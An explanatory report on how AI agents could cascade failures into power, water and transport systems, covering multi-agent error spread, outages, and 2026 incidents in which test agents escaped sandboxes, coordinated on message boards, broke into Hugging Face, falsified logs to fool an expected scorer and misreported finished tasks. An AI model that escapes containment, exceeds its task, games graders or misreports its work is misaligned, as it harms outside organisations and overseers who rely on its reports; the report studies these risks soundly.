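|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 demands |
| 0.1% | 91,000 demands |
| 1% | 9,900 demands |
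| 10% | 1,000 demands |
| 50% | 200 demands |

Even a small share of failures with a common cause removes most of the benefit of having three safeguards. A fourth agent with the same weakness would hardly help, because the common cause would disable it too. If 10% of failures had a common cause, the chance of every safeguard failing would stay at about one in a thousand. The utility gains more if one safeguard doesn't use a language model, such as a pressure-relief valve or a fixed limit in the pump controller. Buying agents built on different models may also help, but it gives the utility more products to test and repair, and a small waterworks may have nobody to do that.

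### Errors that agents pass on

Agents can cause harm without anyone intending it. One agent writes something false in a message, a second treats it as fact and acts on it, and a third takes that action as confirmation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* includes a small test in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The model could correctly answer about 96% of factual questions from the articles at the start, but fewer than 60% by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and a request to make an article funny invites some loss of detail, so the test shows how errors build up rather than how often current agents make them.

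Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested six common software frameworks for teams of agents. They inserted into the first agent's instructions one plausible but outdated notice about a move to a new data source, then counted how many agents relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually relied on it, even in some teams where one agent was assigned to review the others' work.

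In two frameworks with a central coordinator, an error planted in the coordinator reached all the agents, while the same error planted in an ordinary worker reached 9.7% of them in one framework and 15.9% in the other. A false claim inserted into the conversation without any framing seldom survived into the final result, but one phrased like company policy usually did.

Xie and colleagues borrow their explanation from epidemics. Let β be the chance that an error in one agent's message leads a reader of that message to adopt it, and δ the chance in each round that an agent drops the error again. If every agent reads messages from k others, an error that starts small will grow when

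βk > δ.

In teams where all the agents talk to one another, the fitted values were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. Even with k = 1, the left side is about 15 times the right. Cutting links would not be enough to stop such an error, so a defence has to make agents adopt fewer false claims or correct more of them. Xie and colleagues built software that splits each message into separate claims, checks them against a record of verified ones and holds back those that conflict. It kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs, but the tasks were data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge, and none involved physical equipment.

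A coordinator can also catch errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents and four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team structure and task, including web research, finance and software repair. By its measure, errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked separately and had their results merged unchecked, but only 4.4-fold under a coordinator that checked the work. These multiples are less certain than their precision suggests, because the study's statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance.

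The two studies' findings are compatible. A coordinator that checks what it receives contains the workers' errors, but it spreads its own errors to every worker. Its output therefore needs an outside check, preferably by something that does not share its model.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes the most realistic of these tests, run on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, sent messages and traded goods. In one test, a single malicious message passed through all six agents in a group, and each agent disclosed private data and forwarded the message. It circulated for more than 12 minutes and set off over 100 calls to the models, stopping only when the agents reached their action limits. The platform's 30-minute wait between forum posts could not slow the message because it travelled privately from agent to agent.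 In another test, a false accusation against one agent drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which made up supporting evidence. A small share of the agents adopted security habits that limited how far attacks spread.

Microsoft Research also contrasts this result with an earlier test in a simulated market, where planted instructions had almost no effect on strong models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the network, even models like GPT-5 struggled. This suggests that testing agents one at a time can make them seem safer than they are, but the two tests used different models and settings, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the network.

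An error may first become visible far from where it began. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the original fault and the first visible symptom. In 85 of the runs, the fault had crossed from one part of the system to another, typically when one agent passed false information to a second agent, which acted on it. In 90% of one system's failed runs, the system had information that contradicted the error but did not use it. Because the study examined only failures, it can't show how common they are, but it suggests that restarting only the agent that raised the alarm will often leave the cause in place.

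Checking every message takes a lot of computing, so it helps to know where a check would do the most good. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents responded to errors and used this to predict how the whole team would respond. They tested three models and six team structures on question-answering tasks. Compared with teams that looked nothing up, giving looked-up evidence to the agent their method picked raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and increased the text processed by 16%. Part of the accuracy gain presumably came from the evidence itself rather than from choosing the right agent.

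### Agents that undo one another's changes

Agents can also cause trouble when their information is correct. In SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), Joe Vaccaro, a vice president at the network company Cisco, imagines a database that slows down. One agent doubles its capacity to speed it up. A second, assigned to save money, treats the extra capacity as waste and starts merging databases, while a third sends more traffic through them. Two minutes later the database is down, and no agent's log shows an error. The example is hypothetical, and Vaccaro's division sells network-monitoring products, but simple arithmetic shows that the danger is real.

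Suppose a service is short of 100 servers and three agents notice at the same moment. Each adds 100, leaving a surplus of 200. Each then removes 200, leaving a shortage of 400. If n agents each correct a fraction f of the gap at the same time, every round multiplies the gap by

1 − nf.

Autonomous agents can overcorrect when several respond to the same gap between supply and demand and none accounts for the others' corrections. If each corrects the whole gap, one agent closes it, two cause endless swings between shortage and surplus, and three cause swings that double in size every round. If three agents each correct only a fifth of the gap, each round leaves 40% of the previous gap, so it soon shrinks to almost nothing. In general, the gap shrinks toward zero when the number of agents multiplied by the fraction each corrects is between 0 and 2.

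If one agent is set to keep 100 servers running and another is set to keep 60, the number never settles, even if they take turns. Operators can prevent this by putting a single agent in charge of each setting and imposing a waiting time before anyone may reverse a change. Recording the reason for each change also helps, because without a record an agent can't tell whether a change was another agent's decision or a mistake.

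When agents belong to different companies, nobody can assign settings to all of them. Trading programs that reacted to one another without a common owner contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on Schneier on Security, extends the idea in a fictional scenario set in 2028. When a large cloud provider fails, its customers' agents rush to rent servers elsewhere. Agents at the other providers mistake the rush for an attack and block the new customers. Companies switch to their own machines, demand for electricity jumps, and the utilities' agents impose blackouts. The story shows how agents could pass on a failure even though each did its job, but it is not evidence that this could happen.

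### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Programs were already undoing one another's work on a large scale before AI agents ran anything important. On 19 and 20 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to much of the internet, had an outage in northern Virginia that lasted about fourteen and a half hours. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that it put the messaging service Signal out of action for hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the cause, which involved ordinary automation rather than AI agents.

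DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. To reach it, a computer looks up its address in the domain name system (DNS). One program regularly drew up new plans for DynamoDB's addresses. Three copies of a second program applied the plans, each in a separate group of data centres, so that the others could keep working if one failed.

That night one copy was unusually slow. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use before starting to apply it. During the delay, the planner produced many newer plans, and a second copy applied the latest and started deleting old ones. The slow copy then reached the main address and, relying on its outdated check, wrote its old plan over the new one. The second copy's clean-up deleted this very old plan, which removed every address for the database and left the system in a state that none of the three copies could repair.

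Triplication protected AWS against the loss of one copy, but not against a fault in the way the copies worked together.

AWS's DynamoDB database became unreachable at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 and restored the addresses by 2:25, but by then other systems had failed. AWS manages its physical servers through short leases, which a control program has to keep renewing. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, so leases had been running out for more than two and a half hours. When the database returned, the control program tried to renew so many at once that some expired again before it finished, and the added work kept it from making progress. Engineers had no established procedure for this. From 4:14 they limited incoming requests and restarted parts of the system, and by 5:28 they had restored all the leases.

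The backlog then delayed network settings for new servers. Some of these servers failed automatic health checks because their settings had not yet arrived, so the system withdrew them from service, then restored them when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the checking system, which began to withdraw working capacity. AWS detected the problem at 6:52, and engineers resolved it at 9:36 by turning off the automatic withdrawals.

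Afterwards AWS switched off the faulty DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault, and began work on a limit to how much capacity a health-check failure could remove. Both remedies apply to agents too. An agent in place of the DNS programs might have recognised that an empty address record was wrong and restored it. It might also have improvised an untested repair, and three copies of the agent might have tried the same one.

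### Permissions that reach too far

A wrong command from an agent can stop every pumping station its account is allowed to change. If the account covers 200 stations instead of one, a cascade can start from 200 failures. Companies grant broad permissions because narrow ones are tedious to set up and often stop an agent halfway through a job.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when agents were given very broad permissions. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead or break six agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and unrestricted command-line access, in some cases with administrator rights. The agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, carried out destructive commands and passed unsafe practices to one another. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret without checking that the secret had been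 deleted. Several agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not. In a control room, the same error could lead an agent to tell an operator that an open valve was shut.

The study documents examples of failures but does not measure how often they happen. It also records attempts that failed because the agents refused. People started most of the agents' actions, and scheduled tasks often did not run. Each agent worked on an isolated virtual machine, which is a good way to limit damage.

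An incident at Amazon shows how hard it can be to say whether an agent or its permissions caused an outage. In mid-December 2025, AWS customers in one region of mainland China lost Cost Explorer, which tracks their spending, reportedly for about 13 hours. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* gives both explanations. The Financial Times, citing Amazon employees, reported that engineers had let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and re-create the environment", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. The Decoder reports that a senior employee told the newspaper of at least two such outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

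Amazon blames the December event on "user error", a misconfigured access role, and says any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. It says the event affected a single service and prompted no customer inquiries, and it calls the claim of a second outage entirely false. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon also objects to calling the event an outage.

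The accounts of the December event conflict less than they seem to. Amazon told CRN that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, so it does not deny that they were involved. A misconfigured role can allow a deletion, but a person or a program still has to carry it out. Kiro's exact part remains unproven, because Amazon has a product to protect and outsiders can't question the newspaper's sources. No one has reported that the interruption spread to other services. Amazon has since required a second person's review for access to live systems, which is sensible whichever account is right. Limiting the agent's permissions and keeping backups that its account cannot delete would protect against the same mistake.

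### Agents as repairers

Agents could also shorten failures. In the Amazon outage, engineers needed 50 minutes to find the cause of the first failure while leases were running out. An agent that found it in five minutes could have let them restore the database sooner, with fewer leases to renew and perhaps no collapse afterwards. A tool that only reads logs and suggests a cause would provide much of this benefit without needing permission to change anything.

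Energy companies already use AI to predict which grid equipment needs maintenance and to detect unusual events, according to ARI, and other industries use it to find software flaws before attackers do. Most of these tools advise people rather than act alone, so their record is better evidence for AI in monitoring than for autonomous repair. How well agents work together seems to depend on the task. Kim and colleagues found that a team with a coordinator outperformed a single agent by 80.8% on financial analysis, which divides neatly into parts. On planning tasks where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by as much as 70%. Restoring a failed network is often more like these planning tasks than like financial analysis.

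Evidence on autonomous repair is thinner. *KubeIntellect* (2025) describes a team of agents that manages Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines. Tests on a live cluster of four machines measured its response times, resource use and efficiency, but not whether it prevented outages. A survey, *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), cautions that a model asked to judge repairs can rank the explanations for them without establishing that any repair is correct. It adds that a judge from the same model family as the agent may be biased, which is another case of shared weakness. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) envisions self-healing computing systems, but calls for urgent research on how to verify that their actions are safe.

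A repair agent also has to keep working during the failure it is meant to repair. In October 2025, some of AWS's internal tools failed along with the database, and engineers had to restore them before the recovery could continue. An agent hosted in the same data centres might have been unavailable too. In a long blackout, an agent needs electricity and a working data link, and it can't refuel a generator. A utility that plans to rely on one would need to run it on separate equipment with its own power supply, and keep staff who can do the work without it.

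## What have agents already done outside their test environments?

In July 2026, roughly 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that stores and distributes AI models and datasets. No person had told them to attack it. The case is unusually well documented because both companies published accounts and OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' records. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also reached other organisations' systems in 2026. None of these incidents is known to have interrupted an essential service. But they are the best evidence so far of what agents do after they get past a barrier, and of how long people take to notice.

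### Impossible tasks and early warnings

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to break into a practice target through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

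Many of the tasks probably had no solution. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 (22%). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the test's designers estimated that 30–40% were impossible. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Some agents had budgets large enough to work for days. OpenAI found that the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to look for a way out of its sandbox.

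Similar behaviour had appeared two months earlier, in tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from files it could not open, and it tried to break through to the internet to fetch them. Four days later another agent with a missing file left a note on a server that supplied all the agents with software packages, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents were using the server to reach the internet. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden access.

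On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on 4 July the server failed under the agents' heavy use. Staff restoring it found an unauthorised administrator account, rebuilt the server and reported the flaw to its maker. Tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the episode among several signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the managers in charge of incident response had not understood the significance of the message board.

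The outage of 4 July affected only OpenAI's researchers, but it is a real example of agents stopping a shared service by accident. The agents needed the server and had no reason to disable it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July, agents in the new round of tests found another way onto the internet and set up another message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR estimates about 1,200 of them used the board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, with its usual safeguards reduced.

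On 10 July, one agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and it posted them on the board. Early on Saturday, 11 July, it got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal secrets by exploiting a flaw in how the company processed uploaded data. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on the company's systems. Within 13 hours, agents had administrator-level control over several groups of servers.

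After the first method worked, the share of agents on the board that took part rose from about 20% to more than 90%. A few agents assigned work to the others, and the group adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid spoiling one another's efforts. Many agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results might help the rest.

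At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR ranked as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators do not know why. Losing the coordinators reduced the attack but did not end it. On 13 July, some of the remaining agents copied private source code before Hugging Face locked them all out later that day.

### What the agents were looking for

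METR's explanation of the attack differs from early accounts, which described it as a search for the test's answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood member of the team, reports that within four hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, which gave them a cheat for the whole test. But they had also read the paper describing the test, and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check their records and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Most of their later work went into fooling that scorer.

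METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, using the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions. METR classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%, but warns that the classification may contain errors. OpenAI agrees that the agents were trying to cheat but puts more weight on the search for solutions.

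OpenAI had not set up the scorer the agents expected, so an agent could have submitted its flag and passed. Hundreds of agents therefore joined an attack largely because they shared a false belief, much as the teams in the experiments by Xie and colleagues adopted a planted error. The agents did correct some other mistakes. For example, they dropped one theory about why their machines kept restarting after that theory failed to fit new cases.

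Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but they usually continued anyway. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulation. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

OpenAI and METR differ on whether the agents succeeded. OpenAI says the agents "successfully completed" their objectives, while METR found that by 13 July the agents had not discovered a general way to fool the scorer. METR's statement is more specific and fits better with the agents' continued attempts.

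OpenAI's and METR's accounts of the agents' records also appear to conflict. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found falsified output in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%. The cases it found were small, obvious tests, and it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents seem to have meant to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. Either way, for anyone investigating an outage, an agent's own log is weak evidence of what it did unless a separate system has recorded the same events.

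METR's investigation also has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material from their report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They noticed errors in its work but no lies, and said they might have missed a lie.

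### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, with the help of AI software that sorts its security alerts. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that an autonomous agent system had broken in and that it did not know which model the system used. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company has since changed its alert system so that serious alerts reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have slowed its response.

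OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Two days later an alarm led OpenAI to agents that were breaking into its research systems. Some of them ran on a different unreleased model and had used keys that earlier agents left behind. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, so the companies had strong reason to think they were investigating the same attack.

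OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). This was ten days after agents first ran commands at Hugging Face and eight weeks after the OpenAI team first saw agents reach the internet.

Accounts of the attack differ on the model and the dates. OpenAI first described the unnamed model as "pre-release" and "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026), but in August called it a research prototype, comparable in scale to Sol and never intended for release. Fortune (2026) dates the attack from 9 July, whereas OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's servers from 11 July. The earlier date probably includes the agents' preparations, since on 9 July they took over a customer's workspace at Modal, a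 cloud company, and later used it as a base.

OpenAI needed nine days to find all the models it wanted to shut down, even though it controlled the machines. On 20 July it stopped the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 folders they had used for messages. By 23 July it believed it had shut down everything that used the research model's family, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version. Nothing suggests that this version was resisting shutdown.

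### What the attack damaged

The agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle data uploaded to Hugging Face. They also downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys for the company's cloud accounts, internal messaging and private network. According to Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed related to the tests. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or the software it distributes. It rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

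One agent obtained a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's running machines but did not use it that way, citing "huge ethical risks". Agents also proposed a change to the company's private source code, apparently to run a test of their own, but the change never went into use. Both incidents matter more for infrastructure than the stolen files. Many organisations download models and datasets from Hugging Face, so a harmful change to what it distributes could have caused a common-cause failure.

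### Other known cases

A week after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One of the models, Mythos 5, published a harmful package in a public software library, and the package ran on 15 systems. This is a small version of the supply problem described above, since the victims received the code by installing it. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

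Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its own case on 4 August. In a letter to OpenAI, US Representative Casar described two unsanctioned actions by agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Both involved real external accounts and services, and neither was necessary for the task. He also cited a separate incident found by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for OpenAI.

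The message boards extended well beyond OpenAI's own servers. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that agents had used the wiki to exchange messages and that the company stayed quiet about it for weeks. Two days later, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the activity was wider still. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) drew on six independent investigations and concluded that this behaviour did not amount to hacking.

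According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer, and it paused training of its latest models soon afterwards. Probing can mean anything from loading a page to testing it for weaknesses, so this case is harder to assess than the break-ins.

| Case | What agents reached | When the public learned | Reported effect |
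|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Internal servers, private code, credentials | Break-in: 3 days after the lockout. OpenAI's role: 10 days after the first commands | Data and code copied, machines rebuilt |
| Anthropic models in misconfigured tests | Three organisations | 30 July, 3 to 4 months after the earliest cases | Harmful package ran on 15 systems |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's tests | Real external accounts and services | 4 August | Two actions the task did not require |
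| OpenAI agents' outside message boards | A German wiki and at least 12 other sites | September, after weeks of silence about the wiki | Unauthorised messages |
| OpenAI agents on US government sites | Government websites | Late September, after incidents in the summer | Probing |

The table probably leaves out many incidents. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked for a full list of incidents and quoted an employee who had told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Casar (2026) had complained that OpenAI's answers to his questions were insufficient and that it had not released the logs he requested. Most of the public information comes from the companies whose agents misbehaved, so a company that looks harder for incidents and publishes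 more about them can appear worse than one that does neither.

### Near misses, or faulty tests?

Many people see these events as near misses, accidents that luck or a late intervention kept small. Schneier compares the attack on Hugging Face with the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a student released in 1988 and that disabled thousands of computers. He writes that both were experiments that escaped the lab, and he asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the American computer-crime law. The Record reports that Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

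A sceptic could say that the July test was a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI had removed safeguards, told the agents to hack something, given some of them impossible tasks and let them work for days. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model attacked systems outside its task could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products. It also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions in one of those products, would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in each record it checked.

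These results are preliminary and come from the company with most to gain from them, but their direction is plausible. How reassuring they are depends on how many agents are running. Suppose that one test run in 50 leads to an attempt on outside systems, and that the normal safeguards cut this to one in 5,000. A million runs with those safeguards would still produce about 200 attempts. The rate before safeguards should be much lower in ordinary work, most of which isn't an impossible hacking exercise, but nobody has published that rate.

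The behaviour has also appeared outside the hacking test, which weakens the sceptics' claim that the test alone produced it. An agent filling in a spreadsheet made the first attempt to break out, in May. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs behind the research model, because it sometimes earned the model a reward. METR adds that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents with other companies' agents.

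The test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face was unusual, but developers will keep creating similar conditions because they have to test their most capable models with safeguards off to learn what those models can do. They will run these tests on computers connected, at least indirectly, to everyone else's. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But an alert reached its staff on 27 June, and they let the test continue. The company is now building a system that automatically ends a test if nobody responds to an alert, but this would not stop a test that staff had wrongly decided to continue.

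Hugging Face suffered an unauthorised intrusion, and a serious outage there was a near miss. An agent held a key that could delete running machines, and nothing but the agent's own restraint prevented it from deleting them. A power or water failure was much further from happening. The agents were looking for information about a test, and there is no public evidence that they reached operational technology. To cut off a town's water, an agent would have needed a route to the pumps and a reason to interfere with them, and the damage would have had to last longer than the water stored in the tanks.

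The slow detection is the part most likely to recur at a utility. Two technology companies with skilled security staff took days to understand what was happening, and one of them was looking at its own agents. A small waterworks would have fewer people watching and might learn of the problem from its customers. Its agents would probably be less capable and under tighter limits than those in the July test. But attackers can remove such limits, and they would choose a target for the harm they could do.

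## How far can agents help an attacker reach power, water and transport?

An attacker who breaks into a water company's office network can read its email and lock its billing records, but can't stop a pump. To do that, the attacker has to reach the operational technology, work out what the equipment does, get past the devices that protect it, and do more damage than the staff can undo by hand. In 2026 AI agents became very good at breaking into simulated office networks. There is much less evidence about the later stages, and most of it comes from laboratories.

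### Between the office and the pump

Firewalls between a utility's office computers and its control systems can slow an intruder a lot, but they often have gaps. *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a personal blog post by Hammer that draws on American agencies' documents, describes a ransomware attack on a gas company in February 2020. The ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment, spread from the office network to the control network and locked the operators' screens. It didn't touch the controllers, and the company never lost control of the gas. In 2023, intruders at a pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, didn't have to cross an office network, because the station's controller was on the internet with its factory password.

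Unfamiliar equipment is another obstacle. Most offices run the same few operating systems, so an attacker can reuse methods that worked at one company against the next. But two waterworks may have different controllers, connect them differently and label them in ways that only a local engineer understands. An intruder who doesn't know whether valve 14 feeds a town or drains a tank can't plan much more than minor disruption.

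Safety systems limit what even a well-informed intruder can do. A mechanical relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the software commands, and a protective relay disconnects a power line before excess current damages it. These devices protect people and equipment better than they protect the service, since a relay that trips unnecessarily still cuts off power. Railway engineers likewise design signals to show red when something fails, so an attacker would find it easier to stop trains than to make them collide.

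If all this fails, staff can often run the plant by hand. Manual control works well at one pumping station but less well across forty, because someone has to drive to each.

Some services stop even when the attacker never reaches the equipment that runs them. In May 2021, ransomware hit the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast, and the company shut the pipeline down for five days as a precaution. Airlines are even more exposed. In July 2024, Delta couldn't match crews to flights, although its aircraft were working. An agent that can only break into office computers may therefore be able to cause serious disruption across much of transport.

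### AISI's simulated attacks

Britain's AISI measures these skills on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack safely. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections, according to The Decoder. The model starts with access to the network but no passwords, and needs 32 steps to take it over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours, while *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimates 14. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

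*Measuring AI Agents' Progress* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the words and word pieces a model processes), the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 corporate steps, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. Ten times as many tokens improved results by up to 59%, so an attacker could get further by spending more money, without more hacking skill. On the industrial range, the latest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

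In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It failed on Cooling Tower, but AISI noted that it got stuck in the office part of that range, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model completed both ranges.

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced a result on a much harder range, Zero Energy. It simulates the office network of a fictional research company, not a power utility. It has stronger protections than the earlier ranges, and its builders did not plant a route to the goal. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

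| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (office network) | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened office network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
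| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the count for GPT-6 Astra excludes one run that an unrelated fault cut short. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. Some of the other figures are rough because the samples are small. For example, three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%.

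Zero Energy was easier than AISI intended because an error in the set-up let the models reach internal servers from the start, although they still had no passwords. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other differences from a real company. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections, and the network had automated security software but no security team. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI nevertheless told readers to treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because larger budgets and better supporting software could improve them.

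The missing defenders matter most for anyone who wants to apply these results to a utility. On a range, a model can fail as often as it likes. In a real network, each failed attempt may set off an alarm. Suppose an attacker succeeds in a share p of attempts, and that after each failure the defenders have a chance d of noticing and shutting the attacker out for good. The chance that the attacker eventually gets in is

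p / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)].

If each attempt has a 0.3 chance of success, as on Cooling Tower, and nobody is watching, an attacker who keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually. If defenders catch half of the failed attempts, and being caught ends the attack, the attacker's overall chance falls to 46%. If they catch 90%, it falls to 32%. A security team therefore helps a good deal, but even a very attentive one can do little about an attack that works the first time. In that respect, the Astra models' success on every attempt at Zero Energy is more worrying than their speed.

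Peter Haigh, a technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He expects freely downloadable models to have similar abilities during 2027, and their developers' safeguards would not stop attackers from using those abilities.

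### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI came to a similar view of its own models in September 2026, when it classified GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. The framework sets out the safeguards OpenAI requires as models become more dangerous. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has the same classification.

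Under the framework's 2025 edition, a model could reach Critical in two ways. It could find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or it could devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Neither test required the model to stop a turbine or open a valve, so the classification doesn't mean that Astra can cause a blackout.

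Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, makes the classification harder to interpret. It found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The difference may arise because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. AISI also described Zero Energy as hardened, although its builders had missed an open route.

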